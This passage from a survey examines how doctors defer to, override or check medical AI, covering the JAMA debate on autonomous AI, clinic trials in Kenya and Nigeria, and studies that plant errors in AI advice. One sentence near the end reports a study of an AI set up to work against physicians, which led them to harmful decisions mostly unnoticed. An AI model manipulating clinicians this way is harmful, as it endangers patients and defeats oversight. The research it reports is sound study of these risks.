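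The arguments about missing evidence and lost grounds are strongest for software that returns only a score. A doctor who uses an LLM can ask whether it considered the surgery, or mention the surgery and see whether the answer changes. She can also ask the same question twice and look for contradictions. These tests can reveal some failures, though they don't show how the model reached its answer. LLMs may weaken users' grounds in another way. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that reliable answers give people less incentive to understand why the answers are right. Lange's point about communities applies mainly to systems that select what many people read, and hardly at all to a tool that reads mammograms.

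Software updates cause a different problem for the track-record argument. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. A new version can be more accurate on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. A doctor who had learned when to distrust the old version might override the new one in the wrong cases. Developers could report such changes or try to keep new versions compatible with old ones, but Hatherley finds that each remedy has risks or significant limitations.

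### Lange's total evidence view

Lange's alternative is to treat an AI authority's output as a contributory reason, which a person combines with her own reasons. In practice, she defers to the system by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference in any of four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
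- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees with it.
- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks this would help doctors keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for these circumstances. Lange's account also gives human oversight an epistemic purpose, since people are there partly to notice when the system's output deserves less weight. Most arguments for oversight appeal to accountability or autonomy instead.

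A careful preemptionist would do almost the same. She would not defer outside the system's domain, because authority is limited to a domain. Evidence of persistent bias would undermine her reason for treating the system as an expert. Jäger notes that Grundmann lets laypeople reject an outrageous claim when other authorities disagree with it. Lange's condition about independent reasons closely matches Grundmann's requirement that the layperson have no evidence the expert lacks.

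The two views ought to differ when a doctor looks at the same scan as the system, has no other information and thinks the system is wrong. By Lange's general definition, the doctor's reading is a reason and should count for something. But it meets none of the four conditions unless the doctor is about as reliable as the system, so under Lange's rule the doctor defers, as Grundmann would advise. Lange's rule is therefore closer to preemption than to the total evidence view it is meant to spell out.

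The two views still differ about confidence. A strict preemptionist adopts the authority's degree of confidence along with its answer, while someone who weighs all the evidence may accept the same answer but be less sure of it when she reads the evidence differently.

### When overriding the AI improves accuracy

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI system and a doctor answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the results would on average be:

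| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 720 | 180 |
| **AI wrong** | 80 | 20 |

They disagree in 260 cases (26%), and the system is right in 180 of these (69%). If the doctor always follows the system, she gets 900 cases right. If she overrides it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she loses 90 correct answers and gains 40, which leaves 850 correct, or 85%. She does better than she would alone but worse than the system would without her, as the track-record argument implies.

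Preemption leaves out how a doctor's own opinion should affect her confidence in the system's answer. In the same table, the doctor and the system are right in 720 of the 740 cases where they agree, or 97%. So a doctor who always gives the system's answer should be 97% confident in it when she agrees and only 69% confident when she doesn't. If she is 90% confident in both situations, she may skip another test when she disagrees, which is when it would be most useful. Grundmann could fairly reply that his conditions for preemption don't hold here, because a doctor with independent errors has information the system lacks. But then his argument seldom applies to the doctors who are most useful as a check.

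Now suppose that the doctor's own judgement is 98% reliable in a fifth of cases, perhaps because she has seen the condition hundreds of times, and that she can recognise these cases. The system is still right in 90% of them. Out of 1,000 cases, she relies on her own judgement in these 200 and gets 196 right, where the system would have got 180. She follows the system in the other 800 and gets 720 right, which brings her total to 916, or 91.6%. She overrides the system only about 23 times, compared with 130 times for the doctor who did it at random, and about 20 of her 23 overrides are correct.

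This depends on the doctor judging her own reliability correctly. If she feels just as certain in those 200 cases but is right in only 80% of them, she gets 160 right and her total falls to 880. If her errors are independent of the system's, overriding it improves the result only in the kinds of case where she is more reliable than it is. A doctor who is right about a certain kind of scan 85% of the time should still follow a system that is right 90% of the time.

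The gain also depends on the system being no more accurate on the cases the doctor is good at than on other cases. A tumour that is obvious to an experienced doctor may well be easy for the software to detect too. If the system were also 98% reliable in those 200 cases, overriding it there would gain nothing. The best human checker is therefore a doctor who does well on the cases the system tends to get wrong, and this may not be the best doctor overall.

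### High stakes and predictions nobody can check

Sometimes a doctor has no reading of her own to check an AI system's output against. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict a patient's risk that breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, and forms a true belief based on its output. They argue that she still doesn't know that the belief is true, because AI systems can malfunction, she can't check whether this output is correct, and the stakes for the patient are high.

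Schmidt and her co-authors conclude that the doctor was lucky to end up with a true belief, and that luck is incompatible with knowledge. Philosophers often call a belief "safe" if it could not easily have been false. They propose a version of this requirement, Safety\*, which they apply from the doctor's perspective. If the system had malfunctioned, its output might have looked just as normal, so from that perspective the belief could easily have been false. Similarly, someone with a lottery ticket can be almost certain that it will lose, but many philosophers would deny that she knows it will.

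Even if this argument succeeds, it gives the doctor no reason to prefer her own estimate, which could also easily be false and would be wrong more often. High stakes make it dangerous to ignore an accurate prediction as well as to accept a mistaken one. Doctors face the same problem with laboratory tests, which they rarely repeat themselves, although a laboratory can usually run a sample again. The argument does support treating the prediction as an estimate. The doctor could tell the patient that it might be wrong, and look for separate evidence before recommending a harsh treatment.

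In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) argue that this kind of dependence harms medical professionals when they can't assess an output there and then, and so have a moral obligation to comply with it. For example, an intensive care system might recommend giving a drug at once, and the doctor on duty might suspect a mistake but be unable to say why. If she refuses and the patient dies, she will have no good defence. The decision is officially hers, but complying is the only option she could justify.

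A doctor who can't identify her 98% cases is in much the same position, because overriding the system is more likely to harm her patient than to help. This is a problem even though following the system is probably best for the patient, because the hospital and the patient may both be counting on her as an independent check when all she can do is sign off on its recommendation. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven think that designing doctors' digital environment better could address the problem. For example, a screen that listed the records a system had used would show the doctor whether they included yesterday's surgery, which would give her a defensible reason to follow or reject the recommendation.

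### Asking a second doctor

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system can also ask another doctor. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, would require this under what they call the rule of disagreement. The doctor can proceed if a diagnostic AI system confirms her initial diagnosis, but she must get a second opinion from another doctor if it contradicts her.

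Kempt and Nagel reason that two doctors who disagree can explain themselves, challenge each other's reasons and share responsibility for the result. A diagnostic system can't do this, however accurate it is. They compare such a system to a trusted colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis but dies before the doctor in charge can discuss it with them. In their view, the doctor should not simply adopt that diagnosis, even if the colleague had an excellent record. Current LLMs fit this comparison less well, because they can respond to a doctor's reasons. But they may also give way to bad reasons, and they still can't take responsibility.

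In the example above, the rule would give 928 correct answers, or 92.8%, if the second doctor is also right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of both the first doctor and the system. She would pick the right answer in 208 of the 260 disagreements, and the first doctor and the system were already both right in 720 cases. This is better than the result for the doctor who overrides only when she is 98% reliable, and it doesn't require anyone to know when she is right, but it does require 260 extra consultations.

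But doctors often share training and habits, and a second doctor may hesitate to contradict the first. If she merely repeats the first doctor's answer more than about 22% of the time, the rule does worse than always following the system, because two doctors can outvote a more accurate system without adding much information. A hospital that adopts the rule would do well to hide the first diagnosis from the second doctor.

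Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that Kempt and Nagel accept agreement between a doctor and an AI system too readily. The two may reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. Jongsma and Sand therefore argue that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. If the rule were applied consistently, it would call for another physician in both cases, and AI would slow diagnosis instead of speeding it up.

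This seems too strong when errors are independent. In the example, one of the two is wrong whenever they disagree, but both are wrong in only 20 of the 740 cases where they agree. A second opinion is therefore much more useful when they disagree. Jongsma and Sand's worry becomes serious if the doctor and the system share errors, or if the doctor sees the output before forming her own view. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel foresaw that a doctor who sees the machine's diagnosis first could work backwards from it and fit her own to it. One of their solutions is a system that only reacts to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

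Treatment choices are harder to settle this way because there may be no single right answer. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma describe a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. Both options are cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. Waiting for a second opinion could delay urgent treatment, and another doctor might only add a third option.

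Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma suggest finding out what the disagreement is about. The system may have relied mainly on the scan, while the doctor has also seen that the patient is stable and heard about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners. The output might lead her to compromise on a short course of the drugs, but that isn't automatically better than either original plan, and she would need a medical reason for choosing it. How much risk of bleeding to accept in return for protection against a clot is also partly the patient's decision, however accurately the system reads scans.

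## Does a doctor's oversight improve or worsen a more accurate AI?

A doctor can in principle improve on a more accurate AI system by overriding it only in the kinds of case where she is more reliable. Whether doctors manage this in practice became a public dispute in August 2026. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in an essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that AI working alone is likely to give better care than either doctors alone or a doctor and an AI system together, known as hybrid care.

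Their claim covers five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. It leaves out surgery, childbirth and other physical work. They expect AI to be ready to do such tasks alone in some, maybe many, clinical settings by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They think AI's lead will grow because it keeps improving and doctors who rely on it may lose skills, as some colonoscopy studies suggest.

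Two of the four have a financial interest in this prediction. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that his son Neal runs. Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Baker-Butler is a research fellow. When people complained about these interests, the oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. That may be true, but the financial interests are still a good reason to look closely at the studies the essay relies on.

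### Comparisons of AI with doctors

Much of the evidence compares AI with doctors working separately from it. Google's AMIE system and a group of doctors each held text conversations with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, against 50% for the doctors. In another study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, at 19.1% lower cost per case.

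Conditions in some of these studies favoured AI. The doctors in Microsoft's study had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and those in the AMIE study were not used to consulting by text chat. These handicaps could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of a fourfold difference.

These studies don't show what happens when a doctor oversees the AI, because none of the figures above is for the two together. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists three randomised studies that provide all three scores:

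| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management decisions, five written cases (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases (Google's PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

AI helped the doctors in every study, but AI alone always scored highest. Its lead over doctors using AI ranged from less than one percentage point to 16. The 16-point gap comes from a trial with 50 doctors and only six cases. A newer trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found no significant difference between doctors with AI and AI alone, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for either.

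Most of these cases were written summaries or performances by actors. One exception is a study of 76 real emergency patients, in which OpenAI's o1 model gave an exact or nearly exact diagnosis 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for doctors. Both worked from text. The result suggests that AI's advantage in diagnosis is not just an effect of tidy exam cases, but the study did not test doctors and AI together.

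### What pooled experiments found

The essay's more general claim is that when a person checks an AI system that performs better than they do, the results get worse. This claim rests mainly on a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

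Hedges' *g* measures a difference in performance as roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person lowered the AI's performance when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

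In one set of experiments from the meta-analysis, the AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI system was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

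In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the meta-analysis, the person received the AI's output and then made the final decision, which is also the usual arrangement in hybrid care. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. These combinations did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about hybrid care in which, for example, an AI system reads the scan and a doctor examines the patient.

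None of the experiments used a current AI model, and many participants were students or online workers, not doctors. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

A later review, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), analysed 52 studies in clinical settings. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and an AI together rarely do better than whichever of them is better alone. Emanuel and colleagues cite the review in support of their argument, but it supports the claim that doctors usually add nothing to the accuracy of a better system, which is weaker than the claim that they reduce it. If a doctor doesn't reduce accuracy, a hospital might still want her there for other reasons.

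Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. This conflicts with the advice that doctors should reach their own diagnosis first to keep their judgement independent. The finding and the advice could both be right, because seeing the output from the start may make doctors follow it more often, which raises accuracy if the system is good but leaves them less able to catch its mistakes.

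The meta-analysis may also underestimate people because of how researchers designed the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind it. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers. In those conditions, the human–AI combination did slightly better than the better partner alone (*g* = 0.12), and in the others it did slightly worse (−0.17), but neither figure clearly differed from zero.

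The difference was larger when the AI system explained its answers. Explanations were associated with losses when people got no feedback (−0.31) and with gains when they did (0.30, though again the true figure could be zero). Berger and colleagues acknowledge that no study varied feedback at random, so another difference between the studies may be responsible. Their idea is plausible, since people can't learn when to overrule a system unless they find out whether their earlier overrides were right. Doctors often don't find out; a radiologist who dismisses a shadow, for example, may never hear that it was a tumour.

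### Why doctors might reject good advice

Emanuel and colleagues blame the losses partly on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, they report that about 75% of studies on the subject found the effect and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

As an AI system becomes more accurate, it gives doctors more correct advice to reject and less wrong advice to catch. Emanuel made this argument in an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), using the example of a system that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who overrode one in 500 of its correct answers would introduce more errors than she removed, even if she caught all of the system's mistakes.

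The systems in the studies above were nowhere near 99.9% accurate. The argument also treats all errors as equally serious. If the few errors a doctor catches would have been fatal, and the ones she introduces each lead to an unnecessary blood test, her oversight still protects patients. Studies that report only the percentage of correct diagnoses can't show whether this happens.

Emanuel and colleagues compare medicine to chess. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 they no longer could. But unlike a chess program, which has information about the whole board, a medical system has only what someone has told it or entered in the record.

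### The replies from doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, insists that doctors must stay in charge. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asks in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether someone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. He also doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The AMA's framework, published the same week as the essay, makes doctors responsible for weighing the evidence against each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

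These are reasons to keep a doctor, but they don't show that she makes the diagnosis more accurate. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that Parsons and Rodman, doctors at Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But they argue that a human must remain accountable for treatment, because even an accurate AI cannot accept risk or own the outcome. This view is compatible with most of what the JAMA essay says about diagnosis.

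Whyte also objected that some of the cited studies were only simulations and that others contradict the essay's conclusion, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). The cardiologist Eric Topol likewise called the claim unproven. Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real clinics, and says one obstacle is the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment for AI that works alone.

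Robert Wachter, whose book on AI in medicine predicted that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care, raises a more specific objection. He agrees that AI often beats doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, but points out that patients usually don't know which facts are relevant. In an Oxford study, AI did much worse when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written clinical summary.

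In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople in that study were describing someone else's symptoms. They prefer a study of 461 real visits to a virtual urgent care service. An AI system questioned each patient and recommended treatment, then a doctor with access to its recommendations made her own. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the doctors'.

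This is probably the best evidence in the debate that AI can collect its own facts, but it has serious limits. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the complaints were simple, mostly respiratory or urinary, and that the reviewers knew which recommendations came from AI. The system also gave no recommendation in 21% of cases, so a clinic would still have needed doctors for those patients. Doctors who had access to a recommendation may also not have read it.

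Wachter also thinks that replacing doctors could be like replacing a hotel doorman with an automatic door, which opens but does none of the doorman's other work. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. That figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how many of those errors AI would avoid or how many new ones it would make.

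The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, questions whether accuracy on these tasks is the right measure. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve care by measuring processes, such as whether doctors follow guidelines, but only some of those processes turned out to help patients. An AI system that takes a better history or orders more appropriate tests may therefore leave patients no healthier. Ranji cites a trial in Kenya as an example.

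### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most clinicians are clinical officers with a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its AI Consult tool reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they don't have to follow the advice.

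Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent doctors reviewed visit records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

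Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the underlying model, GPT-4o. The reviewers also judged care from the records, which the tool prompts clinicians to write more fully. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, but some clinicians may have written down more answers without asking better questions.

The trial that followed, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's records, and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% in the other group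 (94 of 4,654).

Those raw percentages make AI look slightly worse. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the other group. The adjusted result was not statistically significant either, and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

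Ranji says that AI did not affect treatment failure, but the trial can't show that. A modest benefit remains possible, and it would be hard to detect because about 98% of patients did well with or without AI. Penda also had regular audits and better care than many clinics, which left less to improve. But Ranji is right that records improved without a demonstrable benefit to patients. This is as much a problem for defenders of hybrid care as for Emanuel and colleagues, since the trial tested hybrid care.

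The trial also provides some of the best field evidence of clinicians ignoring good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified only 28.4% of the time.

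If the experts were right, the clinicians missed much of the system's potential benefit. With an earlier version of the tool, Penda's staff also noted many cases in which clinicians disregarded correct advice. The clinicians may have had ordinary reasons, such as a queue of patients or a drug that was out of stock. The experts also rated the advice afterwards, and research in Nigeria suggests that such reviewers may rate AI too generously.

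### A Nigerian study with a doctor in the next room

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked AI-assisted care plans against evidence from the patients themselves, not just their records. At two clinics in Kano, community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan. An LLM then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A doctor examined the same patient separately, decided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. Many patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

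In response to the LLM's feedback, the health workers changed the diagnosis for 41% of patients and the prescriptions for 54%, and most found the feedback helpful. Academic doctors who read the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results were also mixed. The LLM's advice removed some malaria tests that would have been negative, but it added unnecessary tests for the other two conditions and did not significantly increase the number of cases detected.

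The disagreement probably arises because someone who reads only the notes can judge only whether a plan fits them. If a health worker misses a symptom, the LLM and the academic reviewer miss it too, but the doctor who sees the patient may notice it. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved, but the improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

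The results count against both sides of the JAMA debate. Health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, but they were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Following every recommendation would not have helped much either, because those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it.

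The study compared two plans for the same patient, so it isolated the effect of the LLM's feedback well. It could not measure health outcomes because, for ethical reasons, neither plan determined the treatment. It also treated the doctor's judgement as the standard for most decisions, so an AI system that was better than the doctor would have looked wrong whenever they disagreed. The people overseeing the AI had much less training than a doctor, and in 77% of cases they said they would normally have referred the patient to one.

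### What a test of AI alone would need

Neither the Kenyan trial nor the Nigerian study tested AI alone. In Kenya, a clinician made the final decision in both groups, so the trial measured the effect of giving clinicians AI advice. If the advice has no visible effect, it may be wrong, clinicians may ignore it, or it may repeat what they already knew. AI alone could do better than hybrid care if clinicians ignore the advice, but would probably do worse if the advice is wrong.

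Looking only at the patients whose clinicians followed the AI's advice would not solve this. Clinicians probably follow it more often when the case is straightforward or they already agree with the advice, and those patients would tend to do well anyway. Only random assignment can separate the effect of removing the clinician from the effect of having an easier case.

Researchers have begun to test AI that acts with less human involvement. In a 2023 randomised trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite, patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with help from a voice-based AI system. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients whose doctors adjusted the dose took more than 56. The trial measured a result that matters to patients, but insulin dosing is a narrow task with a clear target, and the trial had no group in which a doctor reviewed the AI's decisions.

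Autonomous AI has gone further in eye care than in general medicine, where it is still mostly at the simulation stage. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a review of 109 reports, includes 20 studies of workflows in which AI operates autonomously. In general medicine, a system called MIRA can interview patients, order tests and propose treatment without help. In a 2026 study it diagnosed 87.8% of emergency cases correctly, against 78.1% for doctors, but the study used past patients' records in a simulated hospital system and covered only eight diagnoses. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), described MIRA and a newer version of AMIE as research developments, not systems in use in real hospitals.

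A direct test of the essay's claim would randomly assign patients to a doctor, to a doctor who uses AI, or to an AI system whose decisions take effect without review. The AI system would have to question the patients itself, so that no one else selected the facts for it. Researchers would compare deaths, hospital admissions and treatment failures, and the people who classified these outcomes would not know which group a patient was in. The doctors using AI would need training and feedback, since otherwise AI alone might have better outcomes only because the combined care was bad.

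For safety, patients in the AI group would need a way to reach a doctor, and the researchers would have to report how often they used it. It would be sensible to start with decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adjusting blood pressure medication. A fourth option could be a system that refers cases to doctors only when the AI is uncertain, instead of asking them to approve every decision.

The trial would have to be large. If 2% of patients had a treatment failure, as in Kenya, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take around 11,000 patients in each group by the usual formula, and more if the researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients. Agweyu and colleagues mention simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

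By the time such a trial ended, its AI model would be out of date, as GPT-4o already is. A newer model would probably give better advice, which would help doctors who follow it but make each mistaken override more harmful. Even if hybrid care did better in the trial, that result might not hold for the next model.

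## Do experts notice when the AI is wrong, and what helps them?

A doctor who oversees an AI system can protect patients from its mistakes only if she recognises them. Most trials of medical AI reveal little about this, because a good system makes few mistakes for doctors to catch. Some researchers therefore plant errors in the AI's advice and measure how often doctors accept them.

### A trial with planted errors

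Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan in 2025, later published in NEJM AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They were free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional reference sources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

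*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, her eyelids drooped, and she grew weaker as the day went on. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells, and cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles. The case file contained no electromyogram. A doctor who checked the file could have caught the error from either the antibody result or the missing electromyogram.

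Three doctors scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group a participant was in. Participating doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The two averages are 11.6 points apart, but Qazi and colleagues report a difference of 14 points because they used a statistical model to adjust for other differences between the groups that affect the scores. With only 22 doctors in each group, one group can easily end up with slightly stronger doctors or more answers to the easier cases. Because the adjustment widened the gap, the group with flawed advice probably had a small advantage, which made the advice look less harmful than it was. The margin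 of error runs from about 8 to 20 points, so it matters little which figure is used.

Both figures probably understate the harm from a single wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If those three did no harm, the loss on the other three cases was about twice the average, or 23 to 28 points. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, so some may never have read the errors.

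### Bias towards machines or bad information

Every doctor in the trial had advice from the same source, and only its correctness varied, so this result may not show a bias towards machines. Wrong information from any other source, such as a confident but mistaken diagnosis from a senior colleague, might have had the same effect.

Another control group, given the same flawed recommendations under the name of a human specialist, could show whether doctors have a special bias towards machines. If this group lost as many points as the doctors who thought the advice came from AI, there would be no sign of such a bias. The experiment would also need a group given correct advice under the specialist's name, in case doctors pay more attention to one source than the other, whether it is right or wrong. Automation bias in the strict sense would be the extra loss that wrong advice causes when it is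 labelled as AI advice rather than a specialist's.

The comparison group in Qazi's trial had good AI advice, which probably raised its scores. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore reflect help the other doctors missed, rather than harm from the errors. A comparison with doctors who had no advice would show whether the errors lowered scores below what doctors achieve unaided.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how advice affected doctors when it was labelled as human or as AI. The researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

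Wrong advice sharply reduced doctors' accuracy, and labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference. Among radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, as did 42% of the other doctors. The radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they relied on it just as much. Doctors' stated aversion to algorithms may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they follow algorithmic advice.

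*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a similar result from a newer experiment. Internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at almost the same rate whether they believed an AI system or a human specialist had written them.

The evidence so far suggests that doctors are about as easily misled by people as by machines. It doesn't quite settle the question for LLMs, because the doctors in Gaube's study read advice written by people. An LLM can write a long, fluent argument for a wrong answer and support it with a test that never took place, which few colleagues would do. Researchers would have to present such text under a human name to find out whether it is unusually persuasive.

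Whether doctors show automation bias depends partly on what the term means. If it means too little scrutiny of a machine's advice, doctors can show it even if they are equally credulous towards colleagues. The term can also mean trusting machines more than people, which Qazi's trial could not have detected. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, but it affects which remedy makes sense. Teaching doctors to be wary of computers would achieve little if they trust any confident second opinion too readily. A faulty model can also give the same wrong advice in thousands of clinics, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask.

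Bad advice can also leave doctors worse off than no advice. Bihorac recounts a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 American clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked alone. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found that 225 physicians made far more harmful decisions with an AI set up to work against them, mostly without noticing anything unusual.

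### How often real errors get through

Planted errors show how doctors respond to a mistake, but not how often they will meet one in practice. In Qazi's study, half the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group contained an error, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Researchers also sometimes build up trust first. The first ten suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were all correct, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the radiologists had some reason to believe the later ones.

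*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's errors arose naturally. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings (2.3%) that pathologists made with its help. Twelve of those 120 readings, or 0.2% of the total, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without the AI too.

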